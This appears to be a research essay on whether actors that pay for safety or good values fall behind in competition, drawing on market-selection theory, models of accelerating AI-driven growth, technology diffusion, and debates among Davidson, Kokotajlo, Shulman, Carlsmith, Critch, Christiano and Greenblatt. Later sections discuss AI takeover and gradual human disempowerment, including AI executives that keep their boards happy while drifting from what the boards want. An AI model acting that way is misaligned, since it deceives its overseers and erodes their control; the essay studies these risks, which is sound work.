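Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied traders who discount the future equally and choose how much to save. Those who predict accurately prosper most, and in the long run the others drop out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any Pareto-optimal allocation, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Only beliefs and discount factors (the weight each trader puts on next year relative to this year) determine who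 survives there. Complete markets, in which traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event, produce such allocations.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives a simple example. In every round, one of two events occurs. Traders all invest the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the two events according to the probabilities they assign. When an event occurs, the ratio of one trader's wealth to another's is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If the first trader gave it 60% and the second 40%, the ratio of their wealth grows by a factor of 1.5. Traders' shares of the wealth therefore change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities for competing hypotheses do. If only one trader has the right probabilities, that trader's share tends to 100%.

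Suppose the event is the toss of a fair coin. The rival gives heads a probability of 50%, and the careful party mistakenly gives it 55%, an error of 10%. In a typical run, the careful party's wealth relative to its rival's halves about every 140 tosses, and its share of the total falls to 5% after about 590. In about one run in nine, it is still ahead at that point by luck. If its error is only 1%, so that it gives heads a probability of 50.5%, the same loss takes about 59,000 tosses. An error a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause the same loss because the rate of loss depends on the square of the error. A growth handicap a tenth as large takes only ten times as long.

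A trader who is more willing to save can outlast one whose beliefs are more accurate. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of the trader's discount factor minus a measure of how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. In the coin example, the 10% error lowers the careful party's index by 0.005 per toss, so the careful party can still end up with everything if its discount factor is more than about 0.5% higher than its rival's.

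The difference between a single loss and repeated losses also appears in a theorem from *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025). A trader's regret is how far the logarithm of its wealth has fallen behind what the best fixed investment rule, chosen with hindsight, would have produced. The theorem states that a trader survives if and only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. A constant gap in logarithms is a fixed ratio of wealth, like the ratio of 1 − ε after a single loss. A trader does not survive if the gap grows without limit, however slowly. If the gap after n rounds is 0.1 × ln n, the trader's relative wealth is n^(−0.1), which tends to zero but is still 25% after a million rounds.

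### How long selection takes and when it fails

In these market models, the loser loses wealth through trade rather than slower expansion, so the loss can continue after all resources have been claimed. The main results assume that the economy's total resources stay below some upper limit, and Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if the total grows too quickly. With growth, attitudes to risk can also matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) includes risk aversion in the survival index for an economy whose growth rate some investors misjudge. It finds that even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor who is persistently and badly wrong to dominate the market.

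The same paper finds that, when preferences are equal, investors with incorrect beliefs lose out in the limit, but the process is "excessively slow". Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, find much faster losses in an economy with many assets. In their calibration, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years, halving it about every six years. Earlier studies of single-asset economies had found only modest losses. We therefore can't infer much about the next century from a theorem about who vanishes in the limit unless we also know how many opportunities there are to make the same mistake.

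Incomplete markets can reverse the result. The survey *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes traders who are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Traders with correct beliefs see that the asset is a poor investment at that price, so they consume more now and save less. This is the best choice by their own standards, but their low savings eventually drive them out of the market. Complete markets don't guarantee selection either. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2017) shows that traders with different beliefs can coexist indefinitely if their preferences separate attitudes to risk from the willingness to postpone consumption.

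Death can also interrupt selection. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new people keep entering the market, and those with accurate beliefs die before they can benefit from them. People who grew rich because they were right in the past set the prices. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) find in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that when newcomers without capital keep joining the economy, the most patient people may own all the capital or may share it with others. Public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

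Some of these exceptions depend on human labour and human lifespans, so they may not last. Young people now build up wealth mainly by saving part of their wages, and Trammell expects full automation to end this. Trusts already let people control how fast their heirs spend, and AI agents may be much better at keeping to a fixed plan. Trammell expects that, without redistribution, nearly everything will eventually go to those who start out richest, save the most, commit most firmly to saving, and take about the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. A steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent this, but governments would have to agree on it internationally because owners can move their capital abroad.

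## A handicap under accelerating growth

Under steady growth, a one-time loss never gets worse, but under accelerating growth it can. If an economy's growth rate rises with its size, the larger party also grows faster, so its lead widens even if the two are equally efficient after the loss.

### Why growth might accelerate

Today, a factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that human-level AI and dexterous robots would change this by substituting for almost all skilled labour. Doubling the industry that makes AI and robots would double both the factories and the workers who might find better ways to run them. If those workers found any improvement, output would more than double, and the next doubling would take less time.

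Full automation could also raise the growth rate once, after which the rate would stay constant. Trammell and Korinek's review of the economic literature finds that fully automating production would be enough to raise the rate dramatically, since machines could then build more machines. But a lead widens only if the growth rate keeps rising, which requires productivity to improve as the economy expands.

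*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which automation depends on data, and data accumulates as the economy grows. If output equals capital times productivity, and productivity rises as any positive power of output, output grows past every limit in a finite time. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) look instead at research, where discoveries in one sector help researchers in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces an explosion within six years.

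### When a small lead becomes a large one

Tom Davidson works out what accelerating growth would mean for rival countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He supposes at first that countries don't trade or copy one another, and that each one's output follows

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is its starting output and k is the same constant for all. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Taken literally, the equation makes output infinite at t = 1/(kY0). Since no real economy can do that, assume that growth stops when the leader has grown by a factor of G.

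Turning the equation upside down gives 1/Y(t) = 1/Y0 − kt. Let the rival start at 1 and the careful party at 1 − ε, so that the handicap is a one-time loss of size. The rival reaches G when kt = 1 − 1/G. At that moment 1/Y for the careful party is 1/(1 − ε) − 1 + 1/G, and its size relative to the rival is

(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + εG).

With a 1% handicap, the careful party is half its rival's size when G is 100 and about 1% of its rival's size when G is 10,000. With a 10% handicap, it is half its rival's size when G is only 10. The share model stops being accurate once εG, the handicap multiplied by G, exceeds about 1.

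An ongoing handicap does hardly any more damage than a one-time loss. If the parties start equal but k is smaller by a fraction ε for the careful party, the ratio is 1 / (1 − ε + εG), almost the same as for a one-time loss. Under steady growth, a one-time loss for the sake of safety was nearly harmless and a recurring one could be ruinous, but under accelerating growth either can be ruinous.

The result does depend on how strongly growth accelerates. If the growth rate rises as output to the power ω, the ratio becomes

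[1 + G^ω((1 − ε)^(−ω) − 1)]^(−1/ω),

and Davidson's equation is the case ω = 1. In the gentler case ω = 1/3, output has to grow eightfold before the growth rate doubles. The table gives the careful party's share of the total.

| Growth factor G | 1% handicap, ω = 1 | 10% handicap, ω = 1 | 1% handicap, ω = 1/3 | 10% handicap, ω = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.6% | 32.1% | 49.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 33.2% | 7.6% | 48.8% | 38.7% |
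| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.09% | 44.8% | 15.3% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.0009% | 29.6% | 1.0% |

The bottom rows of the ω = 1 columns shouldn't be taken too literally, because an economy that starts at 3% growth a year and follows Davidson's equation would be doubling every 20 hours after growing 10,000-fold. His argument works with much slower growth, as he shows by measuring the lead in time. Two countries on the same accelerating path stay the same number of years apart, but output doubles more times in those years as growth speeds up. A leader that starts 50% larger is about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3%. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times larger.

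By the same method, a 1% handicap puts the careful party about four months behind, and a 10% handicap puts it 3.6 years behind. If doubling times settle at one year, it ends up at 79% of its rival's size with the 1% handicap and 8% with the 10% handicap. Its share of the total would drop below 1% if doubling times fell to about two and a half weeks with the 1% handicap, or to about six months with the 10% handicap. Davidson finds it plausible that physical infrastructure and cognitive labour could both double in weeks at the limits of technology.

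Even a gap of this size could be temporary. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, the follower can catch up, unless the leader has by then claimed something it can keep, such as the resources of the Solar System.

### Bottlenecks

Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much, as Davidson himself notes. One reason is that the least productive tasks may limit total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential, so unlimited output of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of others. Infinite machine productivity in cognitive tasks worth a third of the American economy would raise output by less than a fifth, given the paper's estimate of how poorly one task substitutes for another.

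They then let automation speed up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, provided that machines can eventually do every task. If people always have to do a few of them, growth ends up at the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. (They call their numbers preliminary.)

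In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise argues that growth won't accelerate until the vast majority of weak links are gone. Similar bottlenecks could slow AI research itself. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress slows if the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, however productive the automated tasks become. Davidson and his co-authors reply that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, so the two camps disagree mainly about how quickly the last tasks will be automated.

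Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists estimates that AI will add anywhere from 0.07 to 30 percentage points to annual growth. The highest comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, but the model's lead author doesn't expect such growth in the United States within ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected American growth of about 2.5% a year. For a scenario in which AI outperforms people at many tasks by 2030 and robots can do nearly all industrial work, their median forecast for 2050 was still only 3.5%, with uncertainty ranging from 1% to 7%. They pointed to the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity, and to the time needed to build power plants and data centres.

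If these economists are right, a handicap does little harm for a long time. At 2% to 2.5% a year, incomes roughly triple in 50 years. Even on Davidson's equation, a threefold expansion would leave the careful party with 49.3% of the total after a 1% handicap and 42.9% after a 10% handicap. But in that equation the loss depends on how much growth occurs, not when. Permanent bottlenecks would therefore reduce the eventual loss, but bottlenecks that only delay an explosion until 2060 or 2100 would not, unless the parties use the time to change their relative positions.

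### Trade

In Davidson's basic argument, the country with the largest economy outgrows the world. Of the four objections he considers, trade changes the calculation most. Countries that trade extensively grow as one economy, so the size of the whole bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, everyone else could form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. To outgrow the world, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output.

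Davidson thinks that a leader in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If United States output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3, its share would reach about 72%. The same gain would raise China's share from a fifth to two thirds. The precedent is loose, since Britain took four centuries and started from almost nothing. Davidson also notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. The shares he lists for them add up to 50.5%, so losing even one small ally could put the bloc below half.

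With only two parties, the threshold is easy to meet. A rival that is 1% larger than the careful party has 50.3% of the total, and if the careful party has a 10% handicap, the rival has 52.6%. But the rival has to stop trading, or trade only on terms that preserve its lead. If the two keep trading freely and split the gains so that their shares stay constant, the careful party loses only in proportion to its handicap. Davidson considers this split a natural and fair-seeming deal.

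Breaking off trade would reduce a country's output because no country is self-sufficient. Many countries contribute essential steps to making computer chips, and the United States would have to rediscover everything the Dutch firm ASML knows about its chip-making machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output doubled every year or every week, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate a deal that lets it pull ahead without losing that output.

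This reply works much better for a country with 70% of world output than for a rival with a lead of 1%. To keep that lead, the rival would need the break to hurt both sides almost equally. If the rival lost 5% more of its output than the careful party did, it would become the smaller of the two and fall further behind as growth accelerated. So a rival whose only advantage is a slightly lower standard of caution has good reason not to start a break.

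### Copying the leader

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can buy, copy or steal the discoveries that a leader has to make for itself. In the twentieth century Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing techniques. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson points out that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of performance rising with computing time, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Followers can also buy access to an AI and train another on its outputs, or buy a robot and take it apart.

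A government could try to stop this, but it would have to forbid its own companies from making very profitable sales. AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. If American companies compete to sell AI services to German manufacturers, German factories will produce the new robots and the robots that those robots build. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks a small group might attempt this after a coup, or the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

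Diffusion doesn't have to be complete to help. Suppose the careful party's growth rate is a weighted average, with weight c on its rival's growth rate, because of techniques they share, and weight 1 − c on the rate that its own size would give it. Its final size relative to its rival is then

(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + εG^(1 − c)).

This reduces to the earlier formula when there is no diffusion, and the handicap never grows when diffusion is complete. When G is 10,000 and c is 50%, a 1% handicap leaves the careful party at 50% of its rival's size, compared with 1% without diffusion. Raising c to 90% leaves it at 97.5%.

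Kokotajlo found a similar effect when he revisited his argument that a lead of between four months and three years might be decisive in a takeoff 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he writes that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two developers to identical cars that set off three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90% of the first car's acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. A developer that produces only a small part of the world's progress therefore finds it very hard to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting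 several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo's reply to Davidson concerns a leader that has superhuman AI while others don't. If the leader's economy runs at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere still need months or years to reverse-engineer and copy a new product, which is obsolete by then. Espionage also becomes harder, because AI systems replace the people a foreign power could bribe or recruit. So the leader can advance faster than others can copy its technology at human speed, and Kokotajlo thought a head start of months might be enough.

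Davidson agreed that there would be less spying but doubted that spying contributes much to diffusion compared with selling and publishing. He also saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with more clues. He was assuming that the followers would have good AI of their own or access to the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining followers working without it. Davidson granted that if software progress were fast enough, six months could be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expected such a burst to run out and the followers then to get AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo expected the industrial growth to be well under way by then.

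A careful party with a 1% or 10% handicap is usually much closer to Davidson's follower than to Kokotajlo's, because it has nearly the same AI as its rival. The exception is when the handicap is a delay. If safety tests hold the party back for six months while its rival's AI is improving at that speed, it may have to copy its rival with far inferior tools.

### How fast technology has spread

Historically, countries were slow to copy new technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimated an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries, but found that the lag fell steeply over time. It was 117 years for cotton-spinning spindles, which they date to 1779. It was 51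 years for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

A follower that copies everything after a fixed lag is in the same position as one that starts late, so its size relative to the leader halves with every doubling that occurs during the lag. With a doubling time of 30 years, roughly the recent figure, a 41-year lag leaves the follower at 39% of the leader's size and a 2-year lag leaves it at 95%. If output doubles every year, the 2-year lag leaves it at 25%. If output doubles every month, the same lag leaves it about 17 million times smaller than the leader. To keep the same relative size as growth accelerates, the follower has to shorten its lag in proportion to the doubling time.

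So far, lags have shrunk faster than growth has sped up. The lag for 4G is almost 60 times shorter than the lag for spindles, and growth hasn't become anything like 60 times faster. This favours Davidson only somewhat, because the three technologies in the study that date from after 1990 are all mobile networks. Their makers were eager to sell them, whereas a leader that wanted to outgrow the world would sell as little as possible. Using a network is also much easier than learning to build one.

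Early arrival doesn't guarantee heavy use, either. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do, although for 4G the figure is 135%. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates adoption delay from intensity of use for 25 technologies by comparing when each country's curve of use begins and how high it runs. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), the delays in poor and rich countries have converged over two centuries, while intensity of use has diverged, which accounts for the divergence of incomes during the twentieth century. These averages cover very unequal countries, however, whereas the careful party begins as its rival's equal and so is more like the countries that adopt first. Fink and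 colleagues estimate that a tenth of countries had the telephone within about a year of its invention, although the median country took 54 years.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured how quickly such gaps close. Countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. In Davidson's equation, a small lead widens at about the leader's own growth rate. If diffusion also closed gaps in output by 4% a year, a small handicap would fade as long as the leader grew more slowly than that. A leader whose growth rate started at 3% would pass 4% after about eight years, and the gap would then widen.

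Diffusion at this fixed pace would help the careful party surprisingly little. With a 1% handicap, the careful party would fall to half its rival's size when G reached nearly 400, compared with 100 without diffusion. But if copying sped up in step with growth, the gap would keep closing however large G became. We can't tell from history which of these will happen, because growth has never accelerated so sharply while some countries had the new technology and others were trying to copy it.

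### Splitting the winners

Davidson's last objection is that the winners could then turn on each other. If 100 people each control 1% of output, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who expect this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody else.

Davidson gives four reasons why this might not stop them. They might simply take the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, or its members might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away. He finds ideology and government power the most convincing.

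The objection is also weaker for people who don't mind risk. If each bloc is a bare majority chosen at random, the process ends with two people each holding half of everything. Everyone starts with a 2% chance of being one of them, so the expected share is still 1%. A person with a handicap does worse if blocs prefer more productive members. The 51 most efficient people would then have no reason to include someone even slightly less efficient than the rest.

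### One company against the world

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else, which he finds unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. Since AI would soon do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour.

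The company would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson values the world's stock of productive capital at about $400 trillion, too much for any company to buy. He supposes instead that the company acquires $1 trillion worth and has nine months to multiply it before a competitor catches up. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, more than everyone else has. Davidson thinks such fast growth is unlikely immediately after human-level AI arrives, when he expects doubling to take about a year. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the nine months should start after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, which makes the faster doubling more plausible. The government would also have strong national security reasons to intervene.

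A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it would have less trouble keeping its techniques to itself. But its success would depend heavily on timing. If a careful company spent just under three days, the first 1% of the nine months, on safety tests, it would still reach $481 trillion. If it spent about four weeks, the first 10%, it would reach only $274 trillion and fail to overtake the rest of the world before its monopoly ended.

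## Values that cost something to keep

The growth models take the handicap as given. But an actor with good values may have almost no handicap if it can postpone acting on those values. It can compete exactly as a rival would, acquire as many resources as possible, and use them for what it cares about once growth is over. In that case ε is close to zero, and the steepness of the loss curve hardly matters.

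### Competing first and spending later

Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-run future, made an early case for waiting in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can also expand at nearly full speed if they delay producing welfare until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies.

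The only thing that must slow the Eudaimonians down is the weight of their extra instructions. Both they and the Locusts would send out self-replicating probes, each carrying an AI, astronomical data and a vast store of technical knowledge. An instruction to produce welfare later might increase this data by a billionth. It could describe exactly what to build, or tell the probe to obey orders that arrive after it. Since data would make up only a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman suggests that the probe might lose a trillionth of its speed. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, and chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more.

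Over the same distance, a careful party would fall behind its rival by 100 million light years if its probes were 1% slower, and by a billion if they were 10% slower. Shulman argues that caring about what happens after the race needn't cause such a handicap, not that a handicap of this size would be harmless.

Even a trillionth would be too much if there were no end to the resources. The faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. But the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the race ends long before such a small difference can matter. (Where burning resources buys useful speed, the Eudaimonians would burn them too, and stop once there was little left to claim.)

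The economist Robin Hanson agreed in the comments, provided that the settlers are patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else until their resources can no longer affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone in the thread replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter doubted that anyone would build probes to create happiness for strangers. Shulman replied that launching the first probes would require mobilising huge resources, and that people would rally more easily around a project to create something they value than one that only makes more probes.

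Shulman also expected few copying errors, because computers can compare redundant copies of an instruction and correct differences. This works well for a probe that builds more probes of the same kind, but it is less reassuring for a party that has to keep inventing cleverer machines, because passing a goal on to a new design is harder than copying it. Suppose the careful party redesigns its AI at each of the 43 doublings between humanity's present energy use and the Sun's output. If each redesign has a 1% chance of losing the party's values, the values have a 65% chance of surviving to the end. If the risk is 10% each time, that chance falls to 1%.

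Checking every design would reduce this risk but slow the party down. If checks removed a 1% risk and slowed growth by 1%, they would be worthwhile, because the party would keep 43% of the total instead of an expected 32%. A rival that would accept any powerful successor, however, could skip the checks and avoid the slowdown.

### Which costs can wait

In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith asked which disadvantages would remain if alignment were easy. He first distinguished labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their children, the parent supplies the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive with AI, but human values might still compete if AI systems can earn money and fight wars for people as well as they could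 for anyone else.

He also distinguished two sources of alignment tax. The first is technical difficulty. It may be hard to make an AI pursue what its makers want, particularly if what they want is hard to measure, but better research could reduce this tax to zero. The second is the content of the values. If winning a contract requires lying, an AI that refuses to lie will lose it however well its makers aligned it.

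Moral constraints are the hardest of these disadvantages to postpone. An actor that refuses to lie, cheat or steal on the way to power can't wait until it has power to apply those scruples. Nor can it postpone its objections to suffering, exploitation or tyranny if the most competitive strategy involves them. The recent success of liberal societies doesn't reassure Carlsmith, because people have tried only a few of the possible political strategies over a century of history.

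Reflection is easier to put off, because a party can decide later how to use flexible influence. But it has to ask beforehand whether its way of acquiring influence is acceptable, and a rival that never asks can act sooner. Carlsmith adds that a rival might also gain an advantage from having no frail biological humans to protect, or from not caring whether its successors share its values. Protecting people takes resources throughout the race, though not necessarily many. A party that cares about its successors' values has to prevent value drift again whenever it builds a new kind of successor.

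Carlsmith concedes that he makes his case easier by choosing which rival to consider. A rival with scruples or vulnerable people of its own would not have the same advantage over an actor with good values. Each item on his list is therefore a handicap only against certain opponents, and how much it matters depends on which opponents arise.

### Why some rivals won't bargain

Competition can also be wasteful for everybody. In an arms race, both sides build up weapons because they fear each other, though both would prefer smaller arsenals. Carlsmith is optimistic about many problems of this kind, because every party has a reason to support an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

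Bargaining can't remove the waste when one side has power-maximising values, because that side doesn't regard it as waste. Suppose that burning up a galaxy would get its owner to the next one slightly sooner. An AI that wants to make paperclips needs the galaxy for paperclips, so it would gladly agree with the careful party that neither should burn anything. An actor with power-maximising values wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so it has nothing to gain from the agreement. It also likes building weapons and won't accept a limit on arsenals. If the careful party holds back on its own, it falls behind.

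The usual remedy is to stop such actors from arising or from becoming too powerful. People could ban anyone from creating them, or enforce limits on growth, reproduction, space settlement and military power. Carlsmith finds this frightening because it requires great foresight and control, and could end in stagnation or totalitarian rule. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of this kind of prevention, at least against power-maximising values.

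Carlsmith is less sure that a world run by power-maximisers would be worthless. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and the world, there would at least be a lot of it. He considers this an open question. He still finds it plausible that such a world would be very bad, and thinks this is reason enough not to simply let the competition run.

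Such an actor could arise without anyone creating it deliberately. Carlsmith suggests that competition may favour anyone who comes to value growth for its own sake, even slightly. Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2021 about how much of an advantage this would be.

### Whether small advantages add up

Critch, an AI safety researcher, imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. Their boards of directors want the companies to serve people, but regular meetings with an AI chief executive slow a company down. The boards hold fewer meetings because their competitors are doing the same, though each board wishes the others would stop cutting back. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

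In a simpler version, two cultures both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one of them comes to favour efficiency over those values, and gradually makes its host culture more productive. The change is too subtle to prompt leaders on either side to meet about it. By the time the other culture feels threatened, the efficient subculture is too powerful for the host culture's leaders to suppress, so the other culture copies it. Critch argued that advantages too small to attract a regulator's attention can add up to large ones over time.

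Christiano asked what advantage the efficient subculture would have. If it deploys unaligned AI and the others won't, the problem is a failure of alignment, which Critch had set aside by assuming that the subculture's technology was aligned with it. If the subculture wins by saving everything, the others can save nearly as much, because a small fraction of their initial resources would be enough to give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life. Christiano estimated that someone who saves 95% while the average is 99% would lose about half of their share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is about 31%. He added that taxes usually move much more than this from high savers to low savers, and that losses from war are even larger.

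Whether the cost of supporting people stays small depends on how it changes as the economy grows. Suppose the rival reinvests all its output and grows at a steady rate, a. The careful party does the same, except that it sets aside a fixed amount for its people each year, equal to a fraction x of its starting output. If both start with 1 unit of wealth, then after time t the rival has e^(at) and the careful party has

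(1 − x)e^(at) + x.

After a lot of growth, the careful party is 1 − x times as large as its rival. It pays for its people every year, but the effect is the same as losing a fraction x of its wealth once at the start. The table compares this with the case where costs rise, for an expansion by a factor of 10^13.

| Cost of supporting people | Final share if the cost starts at 1% of output | Final share if the cost starts at 10% of output |
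|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 49.7% | 47.4% |
| Grows half as fast as the rival's economy | 49.5% | 44.4% |
| Stays a constant fraction of the careful party's output | 42.6% | 4.8% |

Even in the middle row, spending on people grows by a factor of about three million. Christiano is therefore right that an actor can support people generously without losing much influence, as long as the spending grows noticeably more slowly than the economy.

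Critch's stronger example is oversight, because meetings cause delays, and a fixed delay sets an actor back further the faster the economy grows. Critch also warned against treating an almost perfectly aligned system as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero rather than one. Christiano replied that the AI executives in the story were simply misaligned. He said that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

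Critch then proposed a different mechanism, in which people who want influence may find it easiest to invest in the efficient companies or copy them, and those companies may cooperate with one another better than their host countries do. Christiano asked why copying them would be the best strategy. He also doubted that the companies would cooperate, since American manufacturers that gave their discoveries to Chinese ones would do worse than those that charged for them. Critch answered that faster, more creative negotiation might let automated companies reach deals that benefit both sides. He didn't give a concrete example that satisfied Christiano, and planned to develop the idea in another post.

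Shulman, who also took part, thought governments would intervene. The United States, its allies and China produce a large part of world output, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than imminent extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie to them, their leaders would know they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures would erode their control of AI this century until humanity died out. Shulman thought most of the risk would disappear if each AI were reasonably well aligned with its own user.

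Christiano has the stronger argument about saving. Critch identifies a more serious problem with delegation, but it is a handicap only if people can't trust AI that they can't supervise closely.

### Keeping people in charge

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even without a sudden takeover or coordinated power grab by AI. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human labour and thought. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate and listen to them. It loses that reason if it can live off taxes on AI profits. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose business to those that don't, which can then use their wealth to influence politics and culture.

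The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper argues that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this.

Greenblatt disputes that conclusion. If alignment is solved at little extra cost, people who own capital can have AI systems invest it and represent their interests. They only need to decide how the AI systems eventually use the profits, and he expects that wanting to keep their own power will be enough to make them insist on doing so.

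A defender of the paper answered with an example of two teams, each made up of humans and AI. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same but requires that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicted that if only the more powerful team survives, it will be Team A, and its humans will no longer be in power.

Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive, and suggested a version with luck. Team B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. If alignment is solved, Team B's AI can compete in the same way as Team A's and still defer to its humans about the eventual use of resources, so Team B wins almost half the time. If alignment is unsolved, Team B might spend a month on it, with a 50% chance of success. To win, it then needs a starting lead of more than a month, which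 it has in a third of cases, so it both wins and stays in control in a sixth of cases.

That is a severe loss for one month's delay, but its size depends on how close the race is. If the lead could be anything up to 30 months either way, Team B would finish first in 48% of cases and succeed in 24%. Nearly all the remaining loss would come from the possibility that alignment fails. Greenblatt believes the main disagreement is whether alignment takes a one-time effort or a continuing one. His opponent expects the trade-off to persist because, even when an AI is aligned, becoming confident that it is takes a lot of work.

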